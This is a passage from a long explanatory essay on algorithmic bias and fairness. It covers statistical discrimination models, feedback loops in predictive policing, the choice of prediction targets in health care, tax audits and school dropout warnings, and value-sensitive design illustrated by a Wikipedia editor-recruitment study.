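Now suppose the government requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate, and the disadvantaged group is 5 per cent of the workforce. Employers already promote 65 per cent of the favoured group and find it cheapest to continue. Accepting unclear results from the disadvantaged group would raise its rate only to 59 per cent, so employers also promote some of its members who failed. This makes training less worthwhile for that group. Eventually 65 per cent of its members win promotion, but only 44 per cent train, fewer than before the rule. If the government then withdrew the rule, employers would go back to demanding a clear pass from them. The rule therefore treats a symptom, because it equalises promotions but leaves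 the stereotype in place.

The outcome depends on how a lower standard affects training. Accepting unclear results encourages people to train because doing so is more likely to earn them a promotion, whereas promoting people who failed discourages training. In examples like this one, the preference ends the stereotype if fewer than half of workers would train even with the best incentives. Employers then need to promote fewer people who failed, so the preference discourages training less. More generally, Coate and Loury expect a preference to succeed if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training isn't worthwhile for the average worker even with the best incentives.

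Coate and Loury also suggest paying a bonus to disadvantaged workers who win promotion. The bonus rewards training regardless of the standard employers set, and a large enough bonus that is gradually withdrawn can end the stereotype permanently. It fails if employers promote nobody from the group, because workers then don't expect to receive it. Requiring the same standard for everyone would also work, but Coate and Loury assumed that regulators can't see the test results. Where hiring software records a score for each applicant, an auditor may be able to check whether employers apply the same standard.

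In a laboratory version of the model, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype ends. They couldn't reproduce the one in which it persists, because participants invested more in training than the theory predicts. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, found that paying firms to hire from a disadvantaged group practically eliminated discrimination, but a firm that hires fairly while it receives a subsidy may still hold the stereotype. Both results make the pessimistic case look less likely, but laboratory sessions are weak evidence about decisions people make over years, such as whether school is worth the effort.

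### Patrols that produce the evidence for more patrols

Unlike lending and hiring decisions, which change the people they affect, policing decisions can change crime records even if nobody's behaviour changes, because officers find crime mostly where they look for it.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) using drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into a published algorithm from PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes but would have sent extra patrols to black residents at about twice the rate for white residents.

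They then simulated what would happen if officers found 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra crimes entered the records, the algorithm predicted a growing difference in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city.

PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, also noted that the Oakland study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The study therefore shows how the algorithm responds to skewed records, but not what it did in any city.

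Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a mathematical model. In the model, an urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in one neighbourhood and a black ball for every recorded crime in another. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the neighbourhood it represents and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

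In the model, if two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols between them settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the second neighbourhood gets 53.6 per cent of patrols under Ensign and colleagues' formula, compared with its 52.4 per cent share of crime. PredPol's objection therefore has some force for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft. But the error grows as crime rates diverge, and reporting rates vary between neighbourhoods.

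To stop the loop, the police can discard some records of crimes that officers discover, dropping a larger share where they patrol more. They keep every record of a crime that residents report. Suppose officers spend 900 days in one neighbourhood and 100 in another, and find a crime on 10 per cent of days in both. They record 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. If they drop 90 per cent of the first neighbourhood's records and 10 per cent of the second's, each has nine left, which correctly shows equal crime.

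Ensign and colleagues tested this on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. According to the survey-based estimates, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the busier area. The urn simulation eventually sent all patrols there without the correction, but the share settled near 56.7 per cent when the correction was applied. Filtering the records in the same way also brought PredPol's algorithm close to the right ratio, although its predictions remained noisy.

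Police can make this correction without guessing its size because they know how often they patrolled each area, whereas an employer reweighting its files can't tell how many good applicants are missing from them. The correction also applies whenever new records arrive, so it removes a cause of the disparity within the system. But it doesn't remove bias in what officers do on patrol. If they search people more readily in one neighbourhood, each patrol there will still produce more recorded crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if recorded crime doesn't track true crime, and they leave open whether police should use such software at all.

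### Aiming at the later outcome

A lender could also aim directly at raising the disadvantaged group's mean score. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the lending rate that raises the score most within that limit. In the lending example, a bank willing to give up enough profit would lend to 40 per cent of the poorer group and refuse no one in the richer group. The poorer group would gain 12 points and the richer group 42, so the gap would still grow.

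To do this, the bank has to know how loans affect scores. *FairSense* (2025) describes how to simulate a system and its surroundings before deployment, so that designers can look for harmful feedback loops. For a lender, the accuracy of such a simulation is limited by how well its designers understand borrowers.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses past outcomes instead of a formula. Its method, ELF, requires records of earlier decisions and of what happened to people later, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. To estimate the effect of a new model, ELF gives more weight to outcomes that followed decisions the new model would make more often. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new one would approve 80 per cent, each past approval of such an applicant counts 0.8 / 0.5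 = 1.6 times. ELF then tests the new model on held-back data, and returns no model unless the test shows with enough confidence that the later outcomes meet the target.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, aiming to leave neither black nor white people worse off than under the old model. Every model that ELF returned met this aim, but models trained under ordinary fairness rules always left black people worse off. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83 per cent accurate, compared with more than 90 per cent for the others.

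Weber and colleagues used records of real people but generated the later outcomes with a formula in which a favourable prediction directly improved a person's life. A model could therefore meet the target by making more favourable predictions for each group, much as it would under a minimum rate constraint. The target also concerned each group's own progress and did not require the gap between groups to shrink.

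ELF's guarantee also depends on people responding to decisions as they did when the bank collected its data. If the bank waits two years to see how real loans affected people's savings, it may train the new model after interest rates and the job market have changed.

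## How much bias comes from what a system is built to predict?

The corrections described so far mostly don't change the target variable. In the hiring example, an engineer can reweight the managers' ratings or correct those distorted by prejudice, but the model will still predict ratings. Even perfectly accurate labels can lead to bias if they record the wrong thing.

### How an aim becomes a target

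Projects usually begin with a vague aim that someone has to turn into a column of data. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how this happened at a company it calls CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car. One of the researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at CarCorp's American parent company.

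CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance. Dealers had different standards, so the staff first planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company did have rough credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The staff therefore chose to predict whether a person's score was above 500. The models did little better than chance for people with scores close to 500, free data from other sources didn't help, and the company halted the project.

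Each step was reasonable, but the last target would have treated people differently from the first. The matching plan might have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had lent to similar people before, while the 500 threshold would have sent that person to nobody. But matching would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the threshold might have brought them customers they usually overlooked. Passi and Barocas don't say which is fairer. They found that the staff never debated the question, and that the choice depended mostly on what data the company had and what more data would cost.

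Some organisations deliberately choose an unfair target. American colleges can predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A college that splits one poor student's $20,000 scholarship among four richer students, who then pay the rest of their fees, can earn an extra $240,000 over four years. The college could use a model that is equally accurate for every group and still move money from poor students to rich ones.

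### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to examine one widely used program. They had the program's inputs and scores and knew what its developers had trained it to predict, which is unusual for outsiders.

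The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and it was about equally accurate for black and white patients, so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat black patients. Whatever the reasons,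 the program treated low spending as a sign of good health.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The black share of the top group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase only measures how large the gap was, though people sometimes quote it as the result of repairing the software.

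The researchers tested fixes by training three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different target. For each model, they looked at the patients with scores in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
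| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model trained on illness identified fewer high-cost patients but more sick ones.

When Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the features and training method but having the program predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. By this measure, most of the program's bias came from what it was built to predict. The new version was still an experiment, which the researchers hoped to build into a later version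 of the product.

A lower threshold for black patients would also have raised their share of places. But within each group, the score would still have ranked people who receive plenty of care above equally sick people who receive little. A model that predicts illness can also help a white patient who rarely sees a doctor, though the records it uses are imperfect too, because they omit undiagnosed conditions.

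Doctors made the final enrolment decision for most patients but did little to correct the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ordinary checks may also miss a target like this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity, because it reliably measures how much care people use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a statistical method for comparing possible targets, and reports that it could identify the least biased of the three in the table using data from only 1,024 patients. But such a method can only compare targets that somebody has already thought of and recorded.

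### Whether people underpay, or by how much

Research on American tax audits compares changing what a model predicts with keeping the old target and adding fairness constraints. By 2014, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was auditing people with low to middle incomes more often than most richer people, even though random audits showed that richer people were more likely to underpay and underpaid by more. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 71,900 of these random audits to train and test models. They studied disparities between income groups, not races.

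Their first models predicted whether someone had underpaid by at least $200, and others predicted the amount. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90 per cent chance of owing another $500, and a second has a 50 per cent chance of owing another $20,000. The first models would rank the first taxpayer higher because that person is more likely to have underpaid, while the others would rank the second higher because the expected underpayment is $10,000 rather than $450.

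Each model then selected 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, about 1.1 million people, for audit. All the models in the table are random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| What the model predicts | Fairness constraint, by income group | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found no significant underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax was underpaid | None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Whether tax was underpaid | Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
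| Whether tax was underpaid | Equal opportunity | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Whether tax was underpaid | Equalized odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Whether tax was underpaid | Audit rates can't fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| How much tax was underpaid | None | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The model in the first row was rarely wrong about the people it chose, but it chose nobody from the richest fifth. Black, Elzayn and colleagues suggest that underpayment may be easier to predict for people with lower incomes. If so, a model that ranks people by certainty will concentrate on those with lower incomes.

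The equal opportunity and equalized odds constraints moved some audits away from lower-income people, but the model still selected too few of the richest and lost most of the revenue. The constraints also failed to produce the equality they were meant to enforce, because engineers imposed them during training but the IRS could audit only the people at the very top of the ranking. Requiring that audit rates not fall as income rises cost little, but the model met this rule by assigning the same audit rate to everyone above the poorest 30%. A model that predicted the amount of unpaid tax moved audits towards high earners without any constraint and found more than three times as much unpaid tax as the first model.

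The researchers added constraints only to models that predicted whether people had underpaid, so their results don't show that constraints would be useless with a better target.

The new target would also have put about 260,000 people through audits that found no significant underpayment, compared with about 40,000 under the old one. The audits would have cost the IRS about $500 million instead of $80 million, because it often audits richer people in person and poorer people by post. The researchers also tested a spending limit of $125 million, roughly what they estimated the IRS had been spending. When people were audited in order of predicted underpayment within that budget, the new target found $2.2 billion in underpayments, compared with $3.7 billion for the old one.

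The IRS could collect more with that budget if it ranked people by expected revenue per dollar spent. But with that ranking, every model selected almost exclusively people with low incomes, whichever target it used. The most expensive audits cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest, and the IRS treats failure to answer a letter as an admission of underpayment. So a better target can remove a cause of the disparity from the model while the agency's budget and rules continue to produce it.

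### An accurate warning that may not help

Predicting the right outcome still doesn't show how to change it. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to help schools find children who might not finish high school. The system uses more than 40 facts about a student and their school to estimate the chance of graduating on time, and counsellors use the results to decide whom to help first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students the system had scored in eighth grade, at about age 13.

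The system ranked students well. About 97 per cent of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent at high risk. To test whether the high-risk label helped students, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just above and below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These students were almost identical except for the label, so a higher graduation rate among those labelled high risk would suggest that the label had brought them useful help.

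Students just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just outside it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label might have done a lot of good or none. The comparison also covers only students near the cutoff, so it can't show what the label did for those at the greatest risk.

The scores were biased as well. Among students with a graduation rate of about 80 per cent, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached white students before non-white students with the same risk. Engineers could correct this by recalibrating the scores, but moving non-white students up the list for help would improve their chances of graduating only if that help worked.

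Perdomo and colleagues then trained a second model using only information about students' schools and districts, leaving out individual students' grades, attendance and race. They compared the 11 per cent of students each model ranked as most at risk. In the group chosen with individual information, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent in the group chosen with school and district information alone.

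The second model was slightly worse at finding future dropouts, but this might not matter for deciding whom to help. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, tutoring 1,000 students from either group would produce 50 more graduates. This assumes tutoring works equally well in both groups. The figures come from past records, not from a trial.

School-level information works so well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools also give the state a more practical way to improve graduation. The state can reduce class sizes or repair buildings in those five schools, which it can't do for one student at a time. But struggling students in successful schools get a lower priority. Perdomo and colleagues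 also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### Predicting who would benefit

What a school needs to know is how much difference its help would make to a particular student:

benefit = chance of graduating with help − chance of graduating without it

Suppose an adviser would raise one student's chance of graduating from 30 to 32 per cent and another's from 60 to 85 per cent. A risk score ranks the first student above the second, although the adviser would help the second far more. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes two college students who are likely to drop out, one because of academic difficulties and the other to start a company. Their risk scores could be the same, but only the first has much use for academic counselling.

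Nobody can observe both chances for the same student, so designers have to estimate the difference, for instance from a randomised trial. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) notes that schools still often rely on risk scores that contain no information about what help is available. It compares their problem to that of a doctor, who needs to know what is wrong with a patient as well as how likely the patient is to get worse.

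Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that designers should treat a predictive system as a change in policy and test whether it improves people's lives. Some systems do improve them. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so the gain can't be attributed to prediction alone.

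Even a tool designed to identify what would help someone can fail if people don't use it. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe an experiment in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker.

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Illness is a better proxy for benefit than the cost of care is, but it still doesn't measure benefit directly. Someone also has to decide whether help should go to those who would benefit most or to those who are worst off, since they may be different people.

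### Looking for the source at every stage

Emily Black and Daniel Ho, who both worked on the tax study, also co-wrote *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023). In it, they and their colleagues argue that engineers who find a disparity should look for its cause in every choice behind the model, from whether to build it at all to how people use it. Engineers should form a hypothesis about which choice caused the disparity, try an alternative, measure again and repeat. The researchers also surveyed existing work and found that most of it concentrated on the statistical model, with much less on choosing the problem or monitoring the finished system.

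This approach requires a correct diagnosis, which is difficult even for people with training. Black, Naidu and colleagues tested 37 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how bias arises at each stage, the students worked in groups to explain a harm and propose a remedy. One group blamed a child welfare tool's harm to black families on its use of only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused it. Other groups blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more, which was too vague to act on. The exercise was short and took place in one class.

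Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, as Black, Naidu and colleagues described it in 2023, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. If a company's model selects one racial group much less often than another, investigators can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the company's purpose about equally well with a smaller disparity. If they find one, the company may have to use it.

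In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed to such an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The NAACP was concerned that Upstart's model used applicants' education, including which college they had attended. The investigators found a legally relevant gap between black and white applicants. They trained models on different combinations of features and compared the results. They avoided methods that might themselves have broken the law, such as using a separate model for each racial group. They used race to compare finished models, but not to make decisions about applicants.

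The investigators found a model with a smaller gap but lower accuracy, and the law was unclear about how much accuracy a lender must give up. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its model by the time it ended. Black, Naidu and colleagues think that investigators who looked beyond the choice of features might have found a better alternative faster.

A search for an alternative model could include changing the prediction target, but this complicates the legal test, because a court has to decide what the models are for before it can decide whether they serve that purpose equally well. In the health-care experiment, the model trained on illness captured about a quarter less of total costs than the one trained on costs. That would count as worse performance for a company that wanted to find expensive patients, but the same model would count as better for one that wanted to find sick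 patients.

### A technical change that reaches a cause

Changing a system's target is a technical change that can remove the root cause of a disparity within the system. Obermeyer and colleagues' proposal to the manufacturer required only new labels, with no new features or fairness constraints. With those labels, the software is less prone to treat low spending on black patients as a sign of good health. Setting a separate threshold for each race would also have been a technical change, but it would have left the mistake in the score. Critics who use "technical" to mean "superficial" miss this difference. But neither change makes it easier for black patients to see a doctor, so the cause in society remains.

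Choosing the target also involves more than technical judgement. Narayanan argues that engineers have no authority to choose a public system's goals, and objects especially when they choose whatever is easiest to model. Narayanan also argues that organ transplant algorithms have prioritized benefits such as the number of lives saved over other ethical considerations, with little public awareness or debate.

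Officials can't always solve this by writing down their goals before engineers begin. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators often discover what they value only when they compare specific policies. A tax agency may not know how many fruitless audits it would accept for another billion dollars until it sees a table like the one above. Narayanan therefore suggests that people may have to settle a system's goals while engineers build and test it, so that they can see the likely effects of each version.

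## What does value-sensitive design change?

If engineers have no authority to choose a system's goals, someone has to find out what other people want from it. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing that while the design can still change. Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 classification of bias by origin, began developing the method with colleagues in the 1990s.

Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, use "value" loosely for anything that matters to people in their lives, especially morally. The method is based on the claim that designers can build values into technology, which may affect even people who never use it. Designers should therefore think about values openly and early. The method's motto is "progress, not perfection", so a system that still has some bias can count as an improvement.

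### Three kinds of investigation

A conceptual investigation is mostly desk work. The team lists the people a system will affect, works out how it could help or harm them, and defines the values at stake. In the hiring example, "fairness" could mean equal invitation rates, an equal chance for equally good applicants, or a chance to explain a gap in a CV.

An empirical investigation tests those ideas on people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. For example, recruiters might say they treat the model's score as one opinion among several, but a researcher watching them work might find that they never open the files of low scorers.

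In a technical investigation, the team looks at how an existing system helps or hinders the values, or designs a new system to support them. An engineer might redesign the hiring form that disadvantaged parents who had taken leave.

Teams can do these in any order, and they are supposed to go back and forth between them. If the interviews turn up a group that nobody had listed, the team starts the conceptual work again.

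Direct stakeholders use a system, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are affected by it. The patients in the hospital study were indirect stakeholders, because staff used the program that ranked them. A company that tests its software only on its customers can easily miss indirect stakeholders, who are often the people a biased system harms.

Values can also conflict, which researchers call a value tension. An auditor needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check a hiring model for racial bias, but an applicant who wants fair treatment may also want to keep that information private. This conflict is within one person, but conflicts can also arise between people, or between a group and its members.

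### Recruiting editors for Wikipedia

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to algorithms and tried it on English Wikipedia. Volunteers there form WikiProjects, groups that improve the coverage of a subject such as medicine or military history. The groups also help new editors and protect them when others undo their work without good reason. The number of projects peaked at about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and few of those had more than 10 active members. The researchers wanted to build software that would find new members for them.

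They identified three groups of stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers, and Wikipedia as a whole. They relied on earlier research for newcomers and Wikipedia. Nobody had studied what organisers wanted, so they posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied.

The organisers liked the idea of a recruitment tool but tended to prefer editors who already had some experience. Wikipedia as a whole, however, was losing beginners and needed to keep them, and beginners had the most to gain from a mentor. Some organisers trusted only a shared interest in the subject as a sign that an editor would fit in, but a study of more than a thousand projects had found that newcomers with personal ties to members also did well.

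The team settled these conflicts by dropping any option that some stakeholders strongly opposed, favouring options that some liked and nobody strongly opposed, and building several versions where preferences still differed.

The first rule excluded automatic invitations. One organiser wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm", so the software only recommended people, and organisers decided whom to invite. To give beginners a chance, the team ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999. Technically, this is much like setting a separate threshold for each group, but the method added evidence about who wanted which editors, and why.

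Because people disagreed about fit, the team built four ranking algorithms:

- The rule-based algorithm counted a candidate's recent edits to the project's articles.
- The category-based algorithm described the candidate and the project by 12 numbers each, one for each of Wikipedia's main subject categories, and measured how similar they were.
- The bonds-based algorithm counted the messages a candidate had left on members' personal discussion pages.
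- The co-edit algorithm compared the articles that a candidate and a member had edited, dividing the number they shared by √a × √b, where a and b are the numbers of articles each had edited. If a candidate had edited 25 articles, a member 100, and 10 were the same, the similarity was 10 / (5 × 10) = 0.2.

The software delivered its recommendations in four batches over six months. After the first batch, organisers complained that it had suggested vandals, so the team filtered out editors with blocks, bans or warnings. The explanations beside each name hadn't helped organisers, so the team rewrote them. The category-based and bonds-based algorithms confused some organisers, so the team removed both and later reported restoring only the category-based one. The surveys behind these changes went to organisers, so the team seems to have dropped the bonds-based algorithm, which relied on newcomers'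 personal ties, because the people who used the tool didn't understand it.

### What happened to the newcomers

Sixteen organisers from 18 projects used the tool, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They rated the simple rule-based algorithm highest, at an average of 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.33 to 2.76 for the others. They rated beginners and experienced newcomers about equally and invited them at nearly the same rate, so the results would have passed a check for demographic parity.

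Zhu and colleagues then compared the edits each person made to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. They estimated the following changes with a statistical model.

| | Experienced newcomers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm judged them suitable | −98% | −99% |
| Suitable, no message | −62% | −82% |
| Suitable, invitation from an organiser | −19% | −81% |
| Suitable, standard invitation from the researchers | −67% | −88% |
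| Suitable, thank-you note from the researchers | −96% | −66% |

Activity fell in every group, perhaps partly because the team had selected people who had recently been active. But experienced newcomers invited by an organiser kept up far more of their editing than those who received no message, and they didn't edit less elsewhere on Wikipedia to do so.

But the organisers chose whom to invite and could look at a candidate's past edits first, so they may have picked the people who were most likely to stay. The researchers sent their own messages to people chosen at random, and those messages made no detectable difference. Even the large swings in the thank-you row could be due to chance. A personal invitation followed by an organiser's help may well work better than a standard text from a stranger, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but we can't separate that effect from good selection in this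 study.

Beginners gained nothing measurable. One of them told an organiser that they couldn't even find the project's page. Among people who got no message, experienced newcomers kept 38 per cent of their activity and beginners 18 per cent, a gap of 20 percentage points. Among those organisers invited, the gap was 62 points. If the invitations widened the gap, inviting both groups equally made their results less equal, as equal lending rates sometimes did in the credit-score simulations.

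It is also doubtful that the recruitment software addressed a root cause. Earlier research, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that many well-meaning newcomers left Wikipedia after automated tools undid their edits. A WikiProject can shield some newcomers, but the software did nothing about the tools that were undoing their edits. On this reading, careful consultation produced software that was useful to organisers but still treated a symptom.

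The study compared people by experience, not by gender or ethnicity. The researchers also did not compare their software with a recommender that engineers had built without consulting anyone, so the results are better evidence about this tool than about the method.

### What the method adds to a fairness measure

Simon and colleagues want to apply value-sensitive design to algorithmic bias. In their view, it has the same aims as research on fair machine learning, to find bias in existing systems and to build better ones. But fairness researchers generally start with a measure of fairness and then adjust the system to satisfy it. By 2018 they had proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Simon and colleagues complain that people who present technical solutions often play down how disputable each one is.

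A team that used the whole method would have to justify its measure first. At the Ontario college, for example, the team could not calculate from student records whether students care more about getting extra help or about the stigma that may come with it, but it might find out through interviews. The interviews would probably also reveal differences among students, and the team would need people trained in philosophy, law or social science to interpret them. Simon and colleagues admit that such teams are expensive and hard to run.

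They also think that research on fairness has concentrated on prejudice that enters from society and neglected bias that comes from technical limits or appears only in use. One example is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it or to ignore information that contradicts it. A researcher can detect this by watching people use the model's scores, but not by calculating error rates from those scores.

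Simon and colleagues argue for what the method could add, but they don't test it on a system. I find their argument persuasive about choosing a measure, which engineers now often do by guessing. The method helps less after that choice, because consultation can't remove the conflict between error rates in the COMPAS dispute. People who understand that conflict can at least say which error they would rather risk.

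### Reflexive modelling, design justice and "Equity Bias"

Some critics think value-sensitive design wrongly assumes that designers can identify values at the start and then apply them. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, take up this criticism and ask modellers to keep examining their own choices. The Wikipedia team, for instance, learned how much organisers minded vandals only after the team had recommended some vandals.

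Fish and Stark propose four things for modellers to check:

- Value fidelity means that the mathematics fits the value in this particular setting. Someone who understands fairness as equal social standing can't simply equalise a statistic between groups.
- Accuracy covers the proxies and assumptions in a model as well as its predictions.
- Value legibility means dealing with important effects that the model leaves out, either by adding them or in some other way.
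- Value contestation means accepting that people will dispute these choices, and that the modellers are a party to the dispute.

Design justice puts more emphasis on who controls the design process. Sasha Costanza-Chock's 2020 book *Design Justice*, its best-known statement, promotes democratic participation in design. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) considers design justice a compelling alternative to design from above but thinks large commercial projects have trouble adopting it.

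Lockwood's own proposal starts from the view that no system can be neutral, because all knowledge comes from some point of view. Lockwood therefore wants developers to stop trying to remove bias and instead bring in more perspectives, so that people can see and challenge a system's assumptions. Developers would first investigate whose knowledge a system relies on, then design it with the people it affects, and keep reviewing it afterwards. A standing community board could have the power to order a redesign.

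*Equity Bias* states that current approaches address symptoms and not causes, but its examples only partly support this. It says diagnostic software missed liver disease more often in women because the training data was unrepresentative, and more data about women might well correct that. Its example of software for preventing domestic abuse supports the claim better. The designers might assume that every user can safely go to the police or a shelter, and the software could then give dangerous advice. Comparing error rates between groups wouldn't expose that assumption if the labels were based on it too, but a survivor might notice it at once. Both examples are illustrations, and Lockwood doesn't report a trial of the framework.

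### Whose values win?

After consultation produces a list of values, a designer still has to turn the list into software. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020) notes that this step takes judgement and creativity, because the same value can lead to more than one design. Somebody also has to rank the values when they conflict.

One structured answer is a technique called value dams and flows, which works much like the rules in the Wikipedia study. Broad appeal promotes an option and strong objections block it, so anyone the team asks can, in effect, veto an option by objecting strongly enough. This worked well on Wikipedia because most people wanted the tool. In hiring, it could block every option, because managers might strongly oppose any system that overrules them and applicants might strongly oppose any system that doesn't.

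In 2011, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised the deeper objection that the method has no ethical theory behind it. Surveys and interviews show what people value, but not what they ought to value. Suppose that managers sincerely value employees who never take leave. An interviewer would record this value accurately, but the designers would still need a reason to reject it.

Friedman and David Hendry left the theory out on purpose, because people disagree about moral theories too. But the method isn't completely neutral. It comes with a list of 13 values for designers to consider, including privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. The team would at least have to weigh the managers' preference against freedom from bias, though the list gives no rule for deciding which should prevail.

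Jacobs, in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), proposes filling the gap with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, things that people should have a real opportunity to do or be. Designers could then argue for giving weight to a value that nobody they interviewed mentioned, or for disregarding a popular preference.

Taking values from an explicit ethical theory helps less than one might hope. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI and found two that did this. In practice, the theory only replaced one list of values with another and ranked them by priority. The ranking is useful, but people who reject the theory have no reason to accept it.

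*Ethics and Values in Design* (2021) summarises a proposal by Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer to include an advocate in each technical team who would deliberately build values into the design. This makes somebody responsible for choosing which values to include, but it also gives that person a good deal of power over the choice.

### Participation without power

Consulting people doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they say. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which developers use people's unpaid work or consult them mainly for appearance's sake. Consultation can also come too late. In the first of two case studies in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018), Chen and Zhu examined an existing tool. They found several conflicts between values and left them for designers to consider in future versions.

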